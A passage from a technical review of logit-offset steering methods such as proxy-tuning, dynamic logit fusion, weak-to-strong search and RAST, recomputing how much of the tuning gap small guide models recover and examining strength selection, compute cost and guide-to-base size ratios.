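*ProxyThinker* (Xiao, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the three-term rule to models that answer questions about images. The main base model was Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The guides were 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained further to reason, mostly with reinforcement learning, so the offset contains only the effect of that reasoning training.

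The main results all use α = 0.5. Xiao and colleagues also tried 15 strengths, from 0.1 to 1.5, on two mathematics benchmarks. The table shows their results with VL-Rethinker-7B as the guide. The tuned reference is VL-Rethinker-32B, and the fractions are recomputed.

| Benchmark | Base model | Guide | Guided, α = 0.5 | Guided, best α | Tuned reference | Recovery, α = 0.5 | Recovery, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
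| MathVision | 38.4 | 32.3 | 39.2 | 40.3 | 40.5 | 38% | 90% |
| MathVerse | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.1 | 57.2 | 56.9 | 42% | 110% |

The best α raised the scores by only 1.1 and 2.1 points, but this more than doubled the recovery on both tests because the tuning gaps are only 2.1 and 3.1 points.

Xiao and colleagues kept the default in their main results and noted that it did not give the peak scores. But they found the peaks on the same questions that produced the scores, so users should not expect 90% or 110% on new questions. The highest of 15 scores is partly due to luck. MathVision has 3,040 questions, which gives a score near 40% a standard error of about 0.9 points. If all 15 strengths were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too high on average, or roughly 70% of the tuning gap. The actual excess is smaller, since all strengths faced the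 same questions and neighbouring ones often give the same answers. Even so, an excess of half a point would add 24 percentage points to the recovery fraction.

The paper calls the method highly robust to α because strengths from 0.1 to 1.0 could all improve on the base model. That is good evidence that steering helps, but we can infer little from it about how much of the gap steering recovers.

As α approached 1.5, the scores moved towards those of the guide alone. On MathVision the guide scores six points below the base model, so too much guidance can make the fraction negative. Xiao and colleagues plot the guide's own score as the value at infinite α. The rule's limit is different, as the rare-word example shows, so the convergence they observed up to 1.5 may not continue at higher strengths.

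Using one strength for every guide can also distort comparisons between them. On CV-Bench, which tests counting and spatial relations, Xiao and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter model with two 2-billion-parameter guides at α = 0.5. The guide tuned on worked examples scored higher alone, at 61.0% against 58.4% for the one tuned with reinforcement learning. But it lowered the base model's score from 62.7% to 62.5%, while the reinforcement-learning guide raised it to 66.3%. Reinforcement learning may well transfer better, as the paper suggests, but the two kinds of tuning can also shift logits by different amounts, so the guide tuned on worked examples might have done better at another strength.

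### A new strength at every token

A single α also has to suit every token in a reply, but a solution to a word problem may need the guide to set out the steps and the base model to recall a fact. Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Giant's Shoulders*, therefore choose a new α at every token, a method they call dynamic logit fusion. They assume that tuning would move the large model's probabilities as far as it moved the small model's, measured by KL divergence.

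Let B, G and U now stand for the next-token probabilities of the base model, the guide and the untuned guide, and let P be the guided model's probabilities at a given α. The program tries every α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the one that minimizes

[KL(P‖B) − KL(G‖U)]² + [KL(B‖P) − KL(U‖G)]²

The formula has two terms because KL divergence usually changes when the two distributions are swapped. In the two-token example, KL(G‖U) is 0.33 and KL(U‖G) is 0.43. The closest match is at α = 0.9, where the guided model's distances from the base model are 0.38 and 0.37. The second token gets 69% there, compared with 73% at α = 1. The search adds little computation because each model runs only once per token and the program repeats only the arithmetic on their logits.

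The rule doesn't use correct answers, so it can't fit α to the test. Its weakness is that it assumes direct tuning would change the large model's probabilities as much as it changes the small model's. This assumption fails when the large model already prefers the token that tuning would favour, because direct tuning would then hardly change its probabilities.

Fan and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B with guides of 7 billion and 1.1 billion parameters. In the single-task experiment, each of five tests had its own guide. In the multi-task experiment, four guides were available for every question, but the program let only one act at each token to keep the search short. The abstract reports that the 7-billion-parameter guides closed the gap by 96.4% on single tasks and 86.3% on multiple tasks. But these figures are the guided model's average score divided by the tuned reference's, with no base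 score subtracted. The last two columns below are recomputed.

| Experiment | Base model | Guided model | Tuned reference | Gap closed, as published | Same ratio for the base model | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks, 7B guides | 29.9 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 96.4% | 63% | 90% |
| Single tasks, 1.1B guides | 29.9 | 34.9 | 47.8 | 72.9% | 63% | 28% |
| Multiple tasks, 7B guides | 37.9 | 39.4 | 45.7 | 86.3% | 83% | 19% |
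| Multiple tasks, 1.1B guides | 37.9 | 32.6 | 45.7 | 71.3% | 83% | −69% |

By the published measure, the untouched base model would have closed 83% of the gap in the multi-task experiment. With the 1.1-billion-parameter guides, the guided model closed 71.3% of the gap by this measure, even though it scored 5.3 points lower than the base model it was meant to improve.

The method still looks useful. On single tasks with 7-billion-parameter guides, the guide alone recovers 80% of the gap, plain proxy-tuning 81% and dynamic fusion 90%, so almost all of the improvement over the guide comes from varying α. Fan and colleagues also report that dynamic fusion beat fixed strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 on every task, and that it beat the base model when it was given five solved examples in the prompt.

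Results varied widely across the tasks in the multi-task average. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 6.9% to 34.9%, recovering 87% of the gap on that test. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 36.5% to 22.5%, although direct tuning raised it to 62.8%. Fan and colleagues attribute such losses to conflicts between tasks.

*TARo* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a small trained network that takes the logits of the base model and a reward model and sets the weight of each at every token. The paper calls a single global strength fragile because it has to work across subjects, model sizes and every step of a reply. However, the network needs training questions, which have to be kept out of the test just like the questions used to choose a fixed α.

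### Weak-to-strong search, step by step

Weak-to-strong search, which picks among continuations that the base model has written, has three settings: the number of partial texts it keeps (W), the number of continuations it samples from each (K), and the length of a continuation in tokens (L). Zhou and colleagues call the procedure chunk-level beam search:

1. Start with W copies of the prompt.
2. Have the base model write K continuations of L tokens for each partial text, which gives W × K candidates.
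3. Score each candidate by the log of the guide's probability for the reply so far minus the log of the untuned guide's. The score covers the whole reply so far, including the earlier pieces.
4. Keep the W candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest. A finished reply stays in the competition unchanged.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all W texts are finished, then return the one with the highest score.

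Judging a text halfway through is risky in most searches, because a good start can lead to a bad ending. Zhou and colleagues give a reason why it should work here. Let V be the final reward that the guide can expect if it finishes the reply from a given point, minus the KL penalty it will pay on the way. For a guide that has been tuned optimally, each token's log-ratio, multiplied by β, equals the change in V that the token causes. Adding these changes up cancels all the values in between:

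β × log(guide's probability / untuned guide's probability) = V(reply so far) − V(prompt)

V(prompt) is the same for every candidate, so ranking candidates by log-ratio ranks them by how well they are likely to end. The argument has a gap because V assumes that the guide will finish the text, but the base model finishes it in the search.

With W = 1 and no limit on L, the search reduces to best-of-N with N = K. With L = 1 and every token in the vocabulary as a candidate, it reduces to ordinary beam search on the log-ratio, and the base model's preferences have no effect. Between these settings, sampling from the base model keeps the text close to what that model would write. More candidates and shorter pieces move the text further towards the guide's preferences, so W, K and L together set the guidance strength, as α does. Zhou and colleagues warn that too much guidance can over-optimize the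 small pair's reward.

### The GPT-2 experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested the search on two tasks, continuing film reviews in a positive tone and summarizing Reddit posts. For each task, they used a "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges. For reviews, this was a sentiment classifier whose score is the log-odds that a review is positive. It had an accuracy of 92.8% on held-out data. For summaries, they used a version of Llama 2 7B trained on people's choices between summaries, which had a held-out accuracy of 73.6%.

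The gold models labelled the better and worse reply in each pair, and the researchers tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on these pairs. They first trained it on both replies, mainly to teach the format, and then trained it to prefer the better one. GPT-2 after the first stage served as the untuned guide. The base models were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained these large models in the same two stages to serve as tuned references. They scored every system on 1,000 test prompts and averaged the scores over three random seeds.

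For emulated fine-tuning, Zhou and colleagues tried five values of β from 1/4 to 4 (strengths α = 1/β from 4 down to 1/4) and reported the best, whereas the search used W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5 for every model and both tasks. The search was clearly better on summaries despite this disadvantage, which makes that result more convincing. On reviews, emulated fine-tuning came first with α = 4. Its best strength for summaries was 0.5 with GPT-2 Large and 1 with GPT-2 XL, so a value carried over from one task to the other would have been far from the best.

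The best search settings also depend on the task. With 16 candidates in total, the search produced the best reviews with one partial text and 16 continuations, and the best summaries with eight partial texts and two continuations of each. Results from the fixed settings therefore probably understate what the search can do, as the researchers point out. But the search also had the base model write 16 candidates per step, while emulated fine-tuning and the tuned references each wrote one reply.

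Zhou and colleagues describe the summaries as nearly matching the results of direct tuning, but they don't calculate the share of the gap recovered. They give the average rewards in a chart without a table of values, so calculating that share would require estimating the heights of the bars. An appendix lists rewards for individual outputs, but these vary too much to replace the averages. For example, on one review prompt, the untuned Llama 3 8B scored 5.16 and the directly tuned version scored 3.11.

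Even with exact values, the gap may include some effect of the first stage of tuning that the small pair could not transfer, because the references went through both stages and the offset contains only the second. The base models learned the format from their prompts instead, which included two sample summaries for the Reddit task.

The other problem is that the recovery fraction depends on the reward scale. Suppose the average log-odds of a positive review are 2 for the base model, 4.6 for the guided model and 5.4 for the reference. The recovery fraction is then 76%. Converting these scores to probabilities gives 88.1%, 99.0% and 99.6%, and a recovery fraction of 95%. A paper that uses a reward model should state which scale it used and why.

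### What steering costs to run

With W = 4, K = 4 and L = 5, the base model generates 80 tokens for every five added to the reply. A 50-token summary therefore takes ten rounds and 800 sampled tokens, compared with 50 for the tuned reference. Both small models also have to process every candidate. A GPU can process the 16 continuations in parallel, so the user's wait grows by less than 16 times, but the total computation stays the same. With GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, Zhou and colleagues used pieces of 100 tokens because the API stores nothing between calls and must reprocess the whole text each time.

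Proxy-tuning needs much less computation because it generates only one reply. The table gives measured slowdowns relative to the directly tuned large model, except in the last two rows, which use the unsteered base model as the baseline.

| Method and large model | Source | Running time relative to a single model |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy-tuning, Llama 2 13B with a 7B guide | Liu and colleagues | 2.3 to 2.5 times |
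| Proxy-tuning, Llama 2 70B with a 7B guide | Liu and colleagues | 1.4 to 1.6 times |
| Dynamic fusion, Llama 2 13B with a 7B guide | Fan and colleagues | 2.8 times |
| ProxyThinker, Qwen2.5-VL-32B with a 7B guide | Xiao and colleagues | 1.1 times |
| ALIGNBEAM, Llama 8B, default setting | Chawla and colleagues | 5.1 times |
| ALIGNBEAM, budget setting | Chawla and colleagues | about 2 times |

The slowdown is smaller for larger base models because the two 7-billion-parameter models add proportionally less work. Together with Llama 2 70B, they have 1.2 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B alone, but the three models took at least 1.4 times as long, mainly because they ran one after another.

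Better software removes much of this delay. Xiao and colleagues ran the small models at the same time as the large one and finished a set of MathVision questions in 501 seconds on eight GPUs. On the same hardware, the tuned reference took 451 seconds and an older implementation of the same steering took 19,133 seconds. These times cover whole test runs, so they also depend on how much each model wrote. Liu and colleagues ran the three models in parallel and were almost as fast as a tuned model, but they used three GPUs instead of one. Running the models this way can triple the bill with little change in waiting time, so GPU time is a better measure of cost.

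Steering reduces the computation needed for tuning but increases the computation needed for each answer. In Fan and colleagues' timings, tuning took 588 seconds per 1,000 examples for the 7-billion-parameter guide and 1,176 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Answering 1,000 questions took 166 seconds with dynamic fusion and 60 with the directly tuned model. At these rates, the extra answering time offsets the tuning time saved after five or six answers per training example. Direct tuning therefore takes less total computing time for a heavily used system, if the hardware and the weights are available.

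Steering only where it matters could reduce computation. Proxy-tuning changed the base model's top choice at 13.5% of positions on arithmetic problems and 24.6% on ToxiGen. Liu and colleagues found that steering only the first few tokens worked poorly because the base model fell back into endless repetition. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) instead steers selected tokens throughout the reply. It reports alignment similar to that of best-of-8 with about a quarter of the computation, and similar to that of chunk-level beam search with a budget of eight using a quarter to a half of that method's computation.

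### Equal budgets for both end points

If a guided model gets 16 attempts and the other models get one, part of the recovery comes from the extra attempts. Suppose the base model scores 40, the guided model 55 and the tuned reference 60, so the guided model recovers 75% of the gap. If the base model and the reference also get 16 attempts each, and a majority vote raises their scores to 48 and 68, the guided model recovers only 35%.

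The tuned model needs the same larger budget as the base model, because someone who had the tuned model could also run it 16 times. The guide must not pick the winner from the base model's extra attempts, so Zhou and colleagues' best-of-16 baseline, which uses the guide in this way, cannot be the zero point.

The reference can reasonably stay at one answer from the tuned model, since most people use a tuned model that way. A claim that search matches the quality of ordinary direct tuning is meaningful as long as the paper also reports how much computation the search used. The choice of reference hardly matters for proxy-tuning at 70 billion parameters, which adds only 50% to the computation, less than a second answer would need. For search, a paper should report the fraction of the gap recovered both against single answers and at equal computation.

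### A protocol for free settings

1. Choose α, or W, K and L, on the same set-aside questions as the prompts, then fix them before running the test. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) does this for activation steering, a related technique that changes a model's internal activations instead of its logits. It divides the questions in half and fixes the strength on one half, because choosing it on test data would inflate the results. Even so, only 85% to 88% of its test questions were new, so it is worth checking the two sets for overlap.

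2. Limit the range first. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), also about activation steering, suggests finding the largest strength at which the output has not yet visibly degenerated, and then looking for the best value below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. The same order makes sense for offsets. If no spare questions exist, use α = 1 or another default fixed in advance.

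3. Give competing methods and the tuned reference a similar number of attempts at their own settings, such as the sampling temperature. If one method gets five tries and another gets one, say so next to the scores.

4. Run the test at every α in the range and print the whole curve, with the guide's own score beside it. The point at α = 0 should reproduce the base score, which is a useful check on the software. The headline fraction is the one at the α fixed in step 1, even if the curve peaks elsewhere. Where a benchmark has more than one measure, plot each, since Liu and colleagues found that truthfulness and informativeness on TruthfulQA favoured different strengths.

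5. Report GPU time per answer and the number of tokens sampled, all measured on the same hardware. If the guided model costs at least twice as much as the reference, add the recovery fraction with equal budgets for both end points.

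## Comparing guides and base models of different sizes

Steering saves the most training when the guide is much smaller than the base model. The *size ratio* is the base model's parameter count divided by the guide's, so a 7-billion-parameter guide steering a 70-billion-parameter base model has a ratio of 10. Recovery usually falls as the ratio grows, but the ratio alone is a poor predictor of recovery. At ratios between 4.5 and 5, published recovery figures range from 45% to 92%.

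### A guide as large as the base model

Suppose the guide is as large as the base model and started from the same weights. The untuned guide is then the base model itself, and the two cancel:

guided logits = base logits + guide logits − base logits = guide logits

At a size ratio of 1, the guided model is identical to the guide, which is also the tuned reference. Recovery and the guide-alone fraction are therefore both 100% by construction, however well the tuning went. A chart of recovery against size ratio always starts at 100%, so its first point is not evidence that steering works.

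The cancellation requires α = 1 and the same prompt for the base model and the untuned guide. With an equally large guide from another family, the cancellation is incomplete because the untuned guide and the base are different models. Steering a small model with its own tuned version under greedy decoding is a good test of the software, because the output should match the tuned model's almost token for token. A clear difference suggests a bug or a prompt mismatch.

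At any other ratio, exact recovery requires the small pair's offset, multiplied by some α, to match the large model's own shift at every token, apart from a constant. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) states a similar condition for offsets that keep a model from using knowledge of later events. Some choice of small models and strength perfectly recovers the difference between the two large models if and only if that difference is linear in the logits. Nothing guarantees this linearity, so recovery at other ratios has to be measured.

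### Six pairings of Qwen2.5 models

The RAST experiments are the most complete published test of guide and base model size. Ouyang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with guides of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion. The guides and the tuned reference models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public collection of models from several families that were trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining.

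The six benchmarks, all mathematical, are MATH500, AIME 2024, AMC, GSM8K, Minerva (272 undergraduate problems in science and mathematics) and 675 competition problems from OlympiadBench.

Ouyang and colleagues set α to 1 for every pair and allowed 16,384 tokens. They ran each guided and tuned model 32 times at temperature 1 and averaged the share of correct answers. The recovery fractions below are recomputed from their scores.

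| Base model | Guide | Size ratio | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench | GSM8K | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.5B | 4.7 | 41% | 31% | 38% | 52% | 57% | 50% | 45% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 9.3 | 45% | 55% | 25% | 29% | 37% | 31% | 37% |
| 14B | 7B | 2.0 | 94% | 123% | 77% | 74% | 75% | 59% | 84% |
| 32B | 1.5B | 21 | 40% | 38% | 13% | 33% | 31% | 8% | 27% |
| 32B | 7B | 4.6 | 82% | 54% | 35% | 87% | 73% | 50% | 63% |
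| 32B | 14B | 2.3 | 95% | 62% | 74% | 105% | 88% | 85% | 85% |

For a given base model, a larger guide was better on every benchmark. On the 32-billion-parameter model, mean recovery rose from 27% to 63% to 85% as guide size increased. Zhang and colleagues recovered 30% at the same base-to-guide size ratio of 21, using a guide tuned differently.

The two pairs with a base-to-guide size ratio near 2 recovered almost the same share of the tuning gap, 84% and 85%. The two pairs with a ratio near 4.6 differed more. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide recovered 45% on the 7-billion-parameter model, while the 7-billion-parameter guide recovered 63% on the 32-billion-parameter model. The absolute size of the guide may matter as well as the ratio, but a difference in prompts could also explain why these two results differ.

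With the largest base model, the 1.5-billion-parameter guide recovers 32.5% of the gap on Minerva, not the 84.1% printed in the paper. The paper's scores are 21.0 for the base model, 25.1 for the guided model and 33.6 for the reference, so the guide recovers 4.1 of 12.6 points. Using the misprint would raise the mean recovery rate for this guide and base model from 27% to 36%.

### What the large model adds

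Recovery rises partly because the larger guides are better models. The table compares mean scores over the six benchmarks with the guide-alone fraction, which is the recovery from using the guide by itself. All means and fractions are recomputed. The table omits pairs with the 1.5-billion-parameter guide because the paper's results table has no score for that guide on its own.

| Base model | Guide | Base score | Guide score | Guided score | Reference score | Recovery | Guide-alone fraction | Difference |
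|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 7B | 43.3 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 84% | 69% | 15 points |
| 32B | 7B | 45.3 | 50.9 | 53.7 | 58.8 | 63% | 30% | 34 points |
| 32B | 14B | 45.3 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 58.8 | 85% | 65% | 20 points |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, replacing the 7-billion-parameter guide with the 14-billion-parameter one raised recovery by 21 points and the guide-alone fraction by 35. The large model's own contribution, which would be zero at a ratio of 1, therefore shrank from 34 points of the gap to 20.

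Most of that decline comes from GSM8K, where the tuning gap is only 2.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter guide scores 1.2 points below the untuned 32-billion-parameter model there, so its guide-alone fraction is −46%. Without GSM8K, the large model adds 21 percentage points of gap recovery with the smaller guide and 19 with the larger one. In raw scores, it adds 2.8 and 2.7 points. The safer reading is that the large model contributed about the same amount with both guides, and that recovery rose because the larger guide was better to begin with.

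The 32-billion-parameter model with the 7-billion-parameter guide averaged 53.7, nearly the same as the 53.5 that the tuned 14-billion-parameter model averaged by itself. Steering uses 46 billion parameters per token, more than three times as many, so someone who can tune the 14-billion-parameter model could get about the same average with less computation by using it alone. Using it as a guide for the 32-billion-parameter model adds 2.7 points.

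### Do larger base models recover more?

In Ouyang and colleagues' results, recovery rates fell as the base model grew when the guide was held fixed, although they conclude that stronger base models generally have higher rates. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide recovered 45%, 37% and 27% of the tuning gap on successively larger base models. The 7-billion-parameter guide recovered 84% on the 14-billion-parameter model and 63% on the 32-billion-parameter one, and the smaller base model had the higher rate on five of the six benchmarks. The largest base model had its best results with the 14-billion-parameter guide, which was used with no other base model.

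Their main example is GSM8K, where the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 93.1% to 95.3% with the 14-billion-parameter guide. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more under the 7-billion-parameter offset, rising from 87.7% to 91.9%, or 4.2 points against 2.2, although they call this gain "smaller". It is also an instance of the identity, because steering the 7-billion-parameter model with its own tuned version just gives the tuned version, which scores 91.9%, so the recovery is 100%.

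The 7-billion-parameter offset recovered more on the 14-billion-parameter model than on the larger one, so they qualify the claim by suggesting that a wide capability gap may hinder transfer. The results support this suggestion much better than the general claim.

Each guide raised mean scores by a similar number of points on every base model it steered. The 1.5-billion-parameter guide raised them by 4.9, 3.8 and 4.1 points on the three base models, and the 7-billion-parameter guide raised them by 8.7 and 8.4. The tuning gap was 13.5 points at 32 billion parameters and 10.2 at 14 billion, so the fraction recovered can fall for a larger model even when steering adds about as many points.

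Including AIME 2024 makes the decline in the 7-billion-parameter guide's mean recovery look larger than it is. The 14-billion-parameter reference scored only 14.4% on that benchmark, below the tuned 7-billion-parameter model's 15.6%, which explains the 123% recovery. Without AIME, the guide's mean recovery falls from 76% on the 14-billion-parameter model to 65% on the 32-billion-parameter model, a drop of 11 points instead of 21.

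### Differences other than size

The prompt used with the smallest guide, which has 1.5 billion parameters, makes it hard to attribute the RAST results to size alone. According to a footnote, this guide produced smaller gains because the steering prompt did not match the one used in its training. According to an appendix, however, experiments with this guide used a simpler prompt, following the original training setup, because so small a model could not follow the longer template. On either account, the runs with this guide differ from the others in more than size.

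This undermines the comparison between 45% and 63% at similar ratios, since only the first pair has the smallest guide. The decline from 45% to 27% is more reliable because all three pairs share the problem. Across the whole table, doubling the guide's size raises recovery by 16 to 21 points, and doubling the base model's size lowers it by 8 to 17. If recovery depended only on the ratio, the two effects would be equal in size. Without the smallest guide, they are 21 and 17 points, close enough that the experiment can't rule this out.

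The other difference is that Ouyang and colleagues used greedy decoding for the untuned base models and sampling for everything else. Sampling at temperature 1 probably lowers an untuned model's score, because an occasional unlikely token can ruin a solution. A lower base score would raise the lowest recovery fractions most. If sampling lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score from 68.6% to 60%, the guides would look much more alike, because recovery would rise from 40% to 64% with the smallest guide but only from 95% to 97% with the largest.

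Greedy decoding also gives each base model only one attempt at each problem. The 32-billion-parameter model's 3.3% on AIME is one correct answer out of 30. If that model had solved a second problem, the 7-billion-parameter guide's recovery on that test would have fallen from 54% to 46%.

Ouyang and colleagues made a measurement that might explain why larger guides transfer better. They fed 50 MATH500 solutions written by the tuned 32-billion-parameter model to model pairs of different sizes and computed each pair's offset at every token. They compared the offsets by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two offsets point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Recovery was higher where the offsets were more alike, as expected if recovery depends on how closely the small pair's offset matches the large pair's. But they tested only a few combinations of sizes, and the larger guides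 were also better at mathematics, so similarity may not be the cause.

Steering Llama 3.1 70B with an 8-billion-parameter guide raised scores by 1.2 to 6.9 points on five of the benchmarks and from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K. This shows that steering can help when the base model is about nine times the size of the guide, though the results cover only one guide size. They also don't include a tuned 70-billion-parameter model, so we can't calculate how much of the tuning gap steering recovers.

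### One Llama 2 guide on two base models

Proxy-tuning provides a simpler comparison because the guide always has 7 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues used the method to steer Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, which are 1.9 and 10 times the size of the guide. They tested two other kinds of tuning besides instruction following.

For programming, the guide was the Python version of Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 further on general code and then on Python. In CodexEval, the model writes a function that matches a description, and DS-1000 contains problems from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The score is an estimate of how often at least one of ten attempts passes the tests. For the other two tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the guides themselves, on 88,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 7,500 arithmetic problems from GSM. They also tuned the larger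 models on the same data to serve as references. The fractions are recomputed.

| Test | Base model | Base score | Guide | Guided model | Tuned reference | Recovery | Guide-alone fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval | 13B | 33.7 | 68.9 | 65.7 | 78.6 | 71% | 78% |
| CodexEval | 70B | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 32% | 25% |
| DS-1000 | 13B | 26.2 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 56.9 | 54% | 89% |
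| DS-1000 | 70B | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 | 28% | 41% |
| GSM, task tuning | 13B | 6.6 | 40.6 | 43.9 | 51.0 | 84% | 77% |
| GSM, task tuning | 70B | 9.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 76% | 53% |
| TriviaQA | 13B | 36.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 84% | 84% |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 45.2 | 55.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 98% | 59% |

Moving to the larger base model roughly halved recovery on programming, lowered it slightly on arithmetic and raised it on trivia. Liu and colleagues report that average recovery on the two task-specific tests, arithmetic and trivia, was 84.0% with the smaller base model and 86.9% with the larger one. They observe that the benefit does not shrink as the base model grows, which is true of the average but not of arithmetic alone.

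The instruction-following results are also mixed. Recomputed recovery at 13 billion parameters was 95% on AlpacaFarm, 77% on GSM, 100% on ToxiGen, 82% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and 105% on the open-ended version. At 70 billion parameters, it was much lower on GSM (53%) and multiple-choice TruthfulQA (65%), and at least as high on the other three. Mean recovery fell from 92% to 87%, but the mean for the guide alone fell further, from 87% to 76%. At 13 billion parameters, using the guide with the large model recovered only about 5 percentage points more of the gap than the guide alone.

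Someone who already has a guide will care more about the guided scores than about recovery. The guided 70-billion-parameter model outscored the guided 13-billion-parameter model on all nine tests, even where recovery fell. On CodexEval, it scored 70.7 against 65.7. Recovery fell on CodexEval because the tuned reference improved by more than the guided model did, and the larger base model could already solve many of the problems. A sweep that reports only recovery would make the smaller base model look better for programming.

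A larger base model helped on TriviaQA. The guided model beat the guide by only 0.1 points with a 13-billion-parameter base model, but by 6.9 points with a 70-billion-parameter one, almost matching direct tuning. Tuning on trivia probably teaches a model to give short answers in the expected form more than it teaches new facts, and a small model can learn that form as well as a large one while the base model provides the facts.

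In programming, however, the guide alone beat the guided model in three of the four comparisons, by as much as 10.8 points. Steering adds the effect of larger-scale general pretraining to the guide, and Liu and colleagues suggest that such pretraining does not help a model already trained for a particular domain.

This explanation accounts for the failure of steering but not for the results of the directly tuned code models, whose CodexEval scores rose from 68.9 at 7 billion parameters to 89.2 at 70 billion. Large-scale pretraining does help with code if the model trains on code afterwards. The small pair apparently cannot supply the change that code training makes in a large model. Training on that much code is also closer to further pretraining than to learning a style of reply, so the offset can miss more of what the training adds.

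### Four guide sizes on a 72-billion-parameter model

The evaluations of RAST and proxy-tuning measure problem solving and general helpfulness. A much smaller guide can produce a narrower change in a large model's behaviour. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, steered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to rely more on a passage in the prompt than on its own knowledge.

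Researchers tuned two small models on 7,568 examples each, one to follow the passage and one to resist it, and multiplied the difference between their outputs by α. *DExperts* also uses two tuned small models.

To build the test, Wang and colleagues kept questions that the large model answered correctly without help and wrote passages supporting a false answer. The model chose between the two answers, and choosing the passage's answer counted as correct. They rated each question's difficulty by how far the false answer was from the true one, how detailed the passage was and how often the subject appeared in a large text collection. The *sensitivity score* is the share of questions answered correctly, weighted by difficulty.

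With 7-billion-parameter guides, the score rose from 42.6 to 89.3 on questions from the MuSiQue dataset and from 43.6 to 92.2 on questions from PopQA. Wang and colleagues then tried guides of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smallest had a slight effect that grew with α. The 3-billion-parameter guides did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter ones, and occasionally slightly better. Wang and colleagues call the effect of the 1.5-billion-parameter guides very significant in the text but marginal in the chart's caption.

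The large model is 24 times the size of the 3-billion-parameter guides, a slightly higher ratio than the one at which RAST recovered 27% of the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that small guides suffice because they only have to control how much the large model relies on the passage, and do not need broad knowledge. The *DExperts* experiments on toxicity fit this explanation, as small steering models worked at least as well as large ones. By contrast, when Fan and colleagues replaced 7-billion-parameter guides with 1.1-billion-parameter ones on a mix of mostly knowledge and reasoning tasks, recovery fell from 90% to 28%.

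The study has no tuned 72-billion-parameter model for comparison, so it measures the strength of the effect but not the fraction of the tuning gap that a guide recovers. Scores near 90 also leave little room for a larger guide to do better. If the 3- and 7-billion-parameter guides both score close to the maximum, the test can't show which has the better offset. The study reports its results in a chart without a table of values, so a finer comparison isn't possible.

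### Size comparisons from 2026

*Logit Grafting* gives the clearest sign that size ratio alone does not determine how much of the gap a guide recovers. It reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter guide recovered 84% to 92% of the gap on mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter base model of the same family. RAST recovered 45% with models of the same sizes. The difference must come from something else, such as the kind of tuning, the prompts or the benchmarks. If tuning mainly taught the models a format for their answers, a small guide could pass most of that on to the base model. The steered model beat the guide in "several settings", which suggests that it did not in others, so some of the high recovery may reflect the guide's own ability.

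*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) paired a 7-billion-parameter guide with base models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and compared each pair with a directly tuned model of the same size as the base. At 70 billion parameters, 10 times the guide's size, the guided model scored 82.5% and the tuned model 82.0%, so the guide recovered slightly more than 100% of the tuning gap.

This is a good design for studying the base model's size, but the guide's training signal is unusual. Shen and colleagues prompt a large model to behave helpfully and unhelpfully, measure how much each token's probability differs between the two, and train the guide on scores derived from those differences. The signal therefore comes from a model's own responses to instructions, whereas an ordinary offset comes from comparing a small model before and after tuning. The references were also trained differently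 from the guide, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The result is evidence that a guide can steer a model ten times its size, but it doesn't predict how much of the tuning gap proxy-tuning would recover.

Feng and colleagues used the change in one 1.5-billion-parameter pair to train, rather than steer, three larger models. Qwen3-1.7B gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.4 on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B gained 5.1 and 3.2, and R1-Distill-7B gained 6.4 and 8.3. The largest model therefore gained more than the middle one on both tests. Qwen3-4B had by far the highest starting scores, 72.5% and 65.6%, so its smaller gains may reflect how little it had left to learn. Differences in starting scores can hide any effect of size when models come from different families.

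### One strength may not suit every pair

All the RAST pairs used α = 1, which may not be fair to all of them because the same α can be strong guidance with one pair and weak guidance with another. Feng and colleagues point out that the size of an offset depends on how far tuning pushed the small model. In the derivation from reward maximization, the offset is the reward divided by the small model's KL coefficient β, and the two models alone don't determine either number. In their training method, Feng and colleagues adjust the large model's own KL coefficient during training instead of fixing it in advance.

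The scale of the base model's logits may also change with its size. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the difference between the largest and the 16th-largest logit was 14.0 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 20.9 in the 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's experiment added a teacher's logits to a student's without subtracting those of an untuned model. Students with flat logits followed the teacher more than students with sharp ones, so the experimenters tried rescaling the logits to a common spread before adding them.

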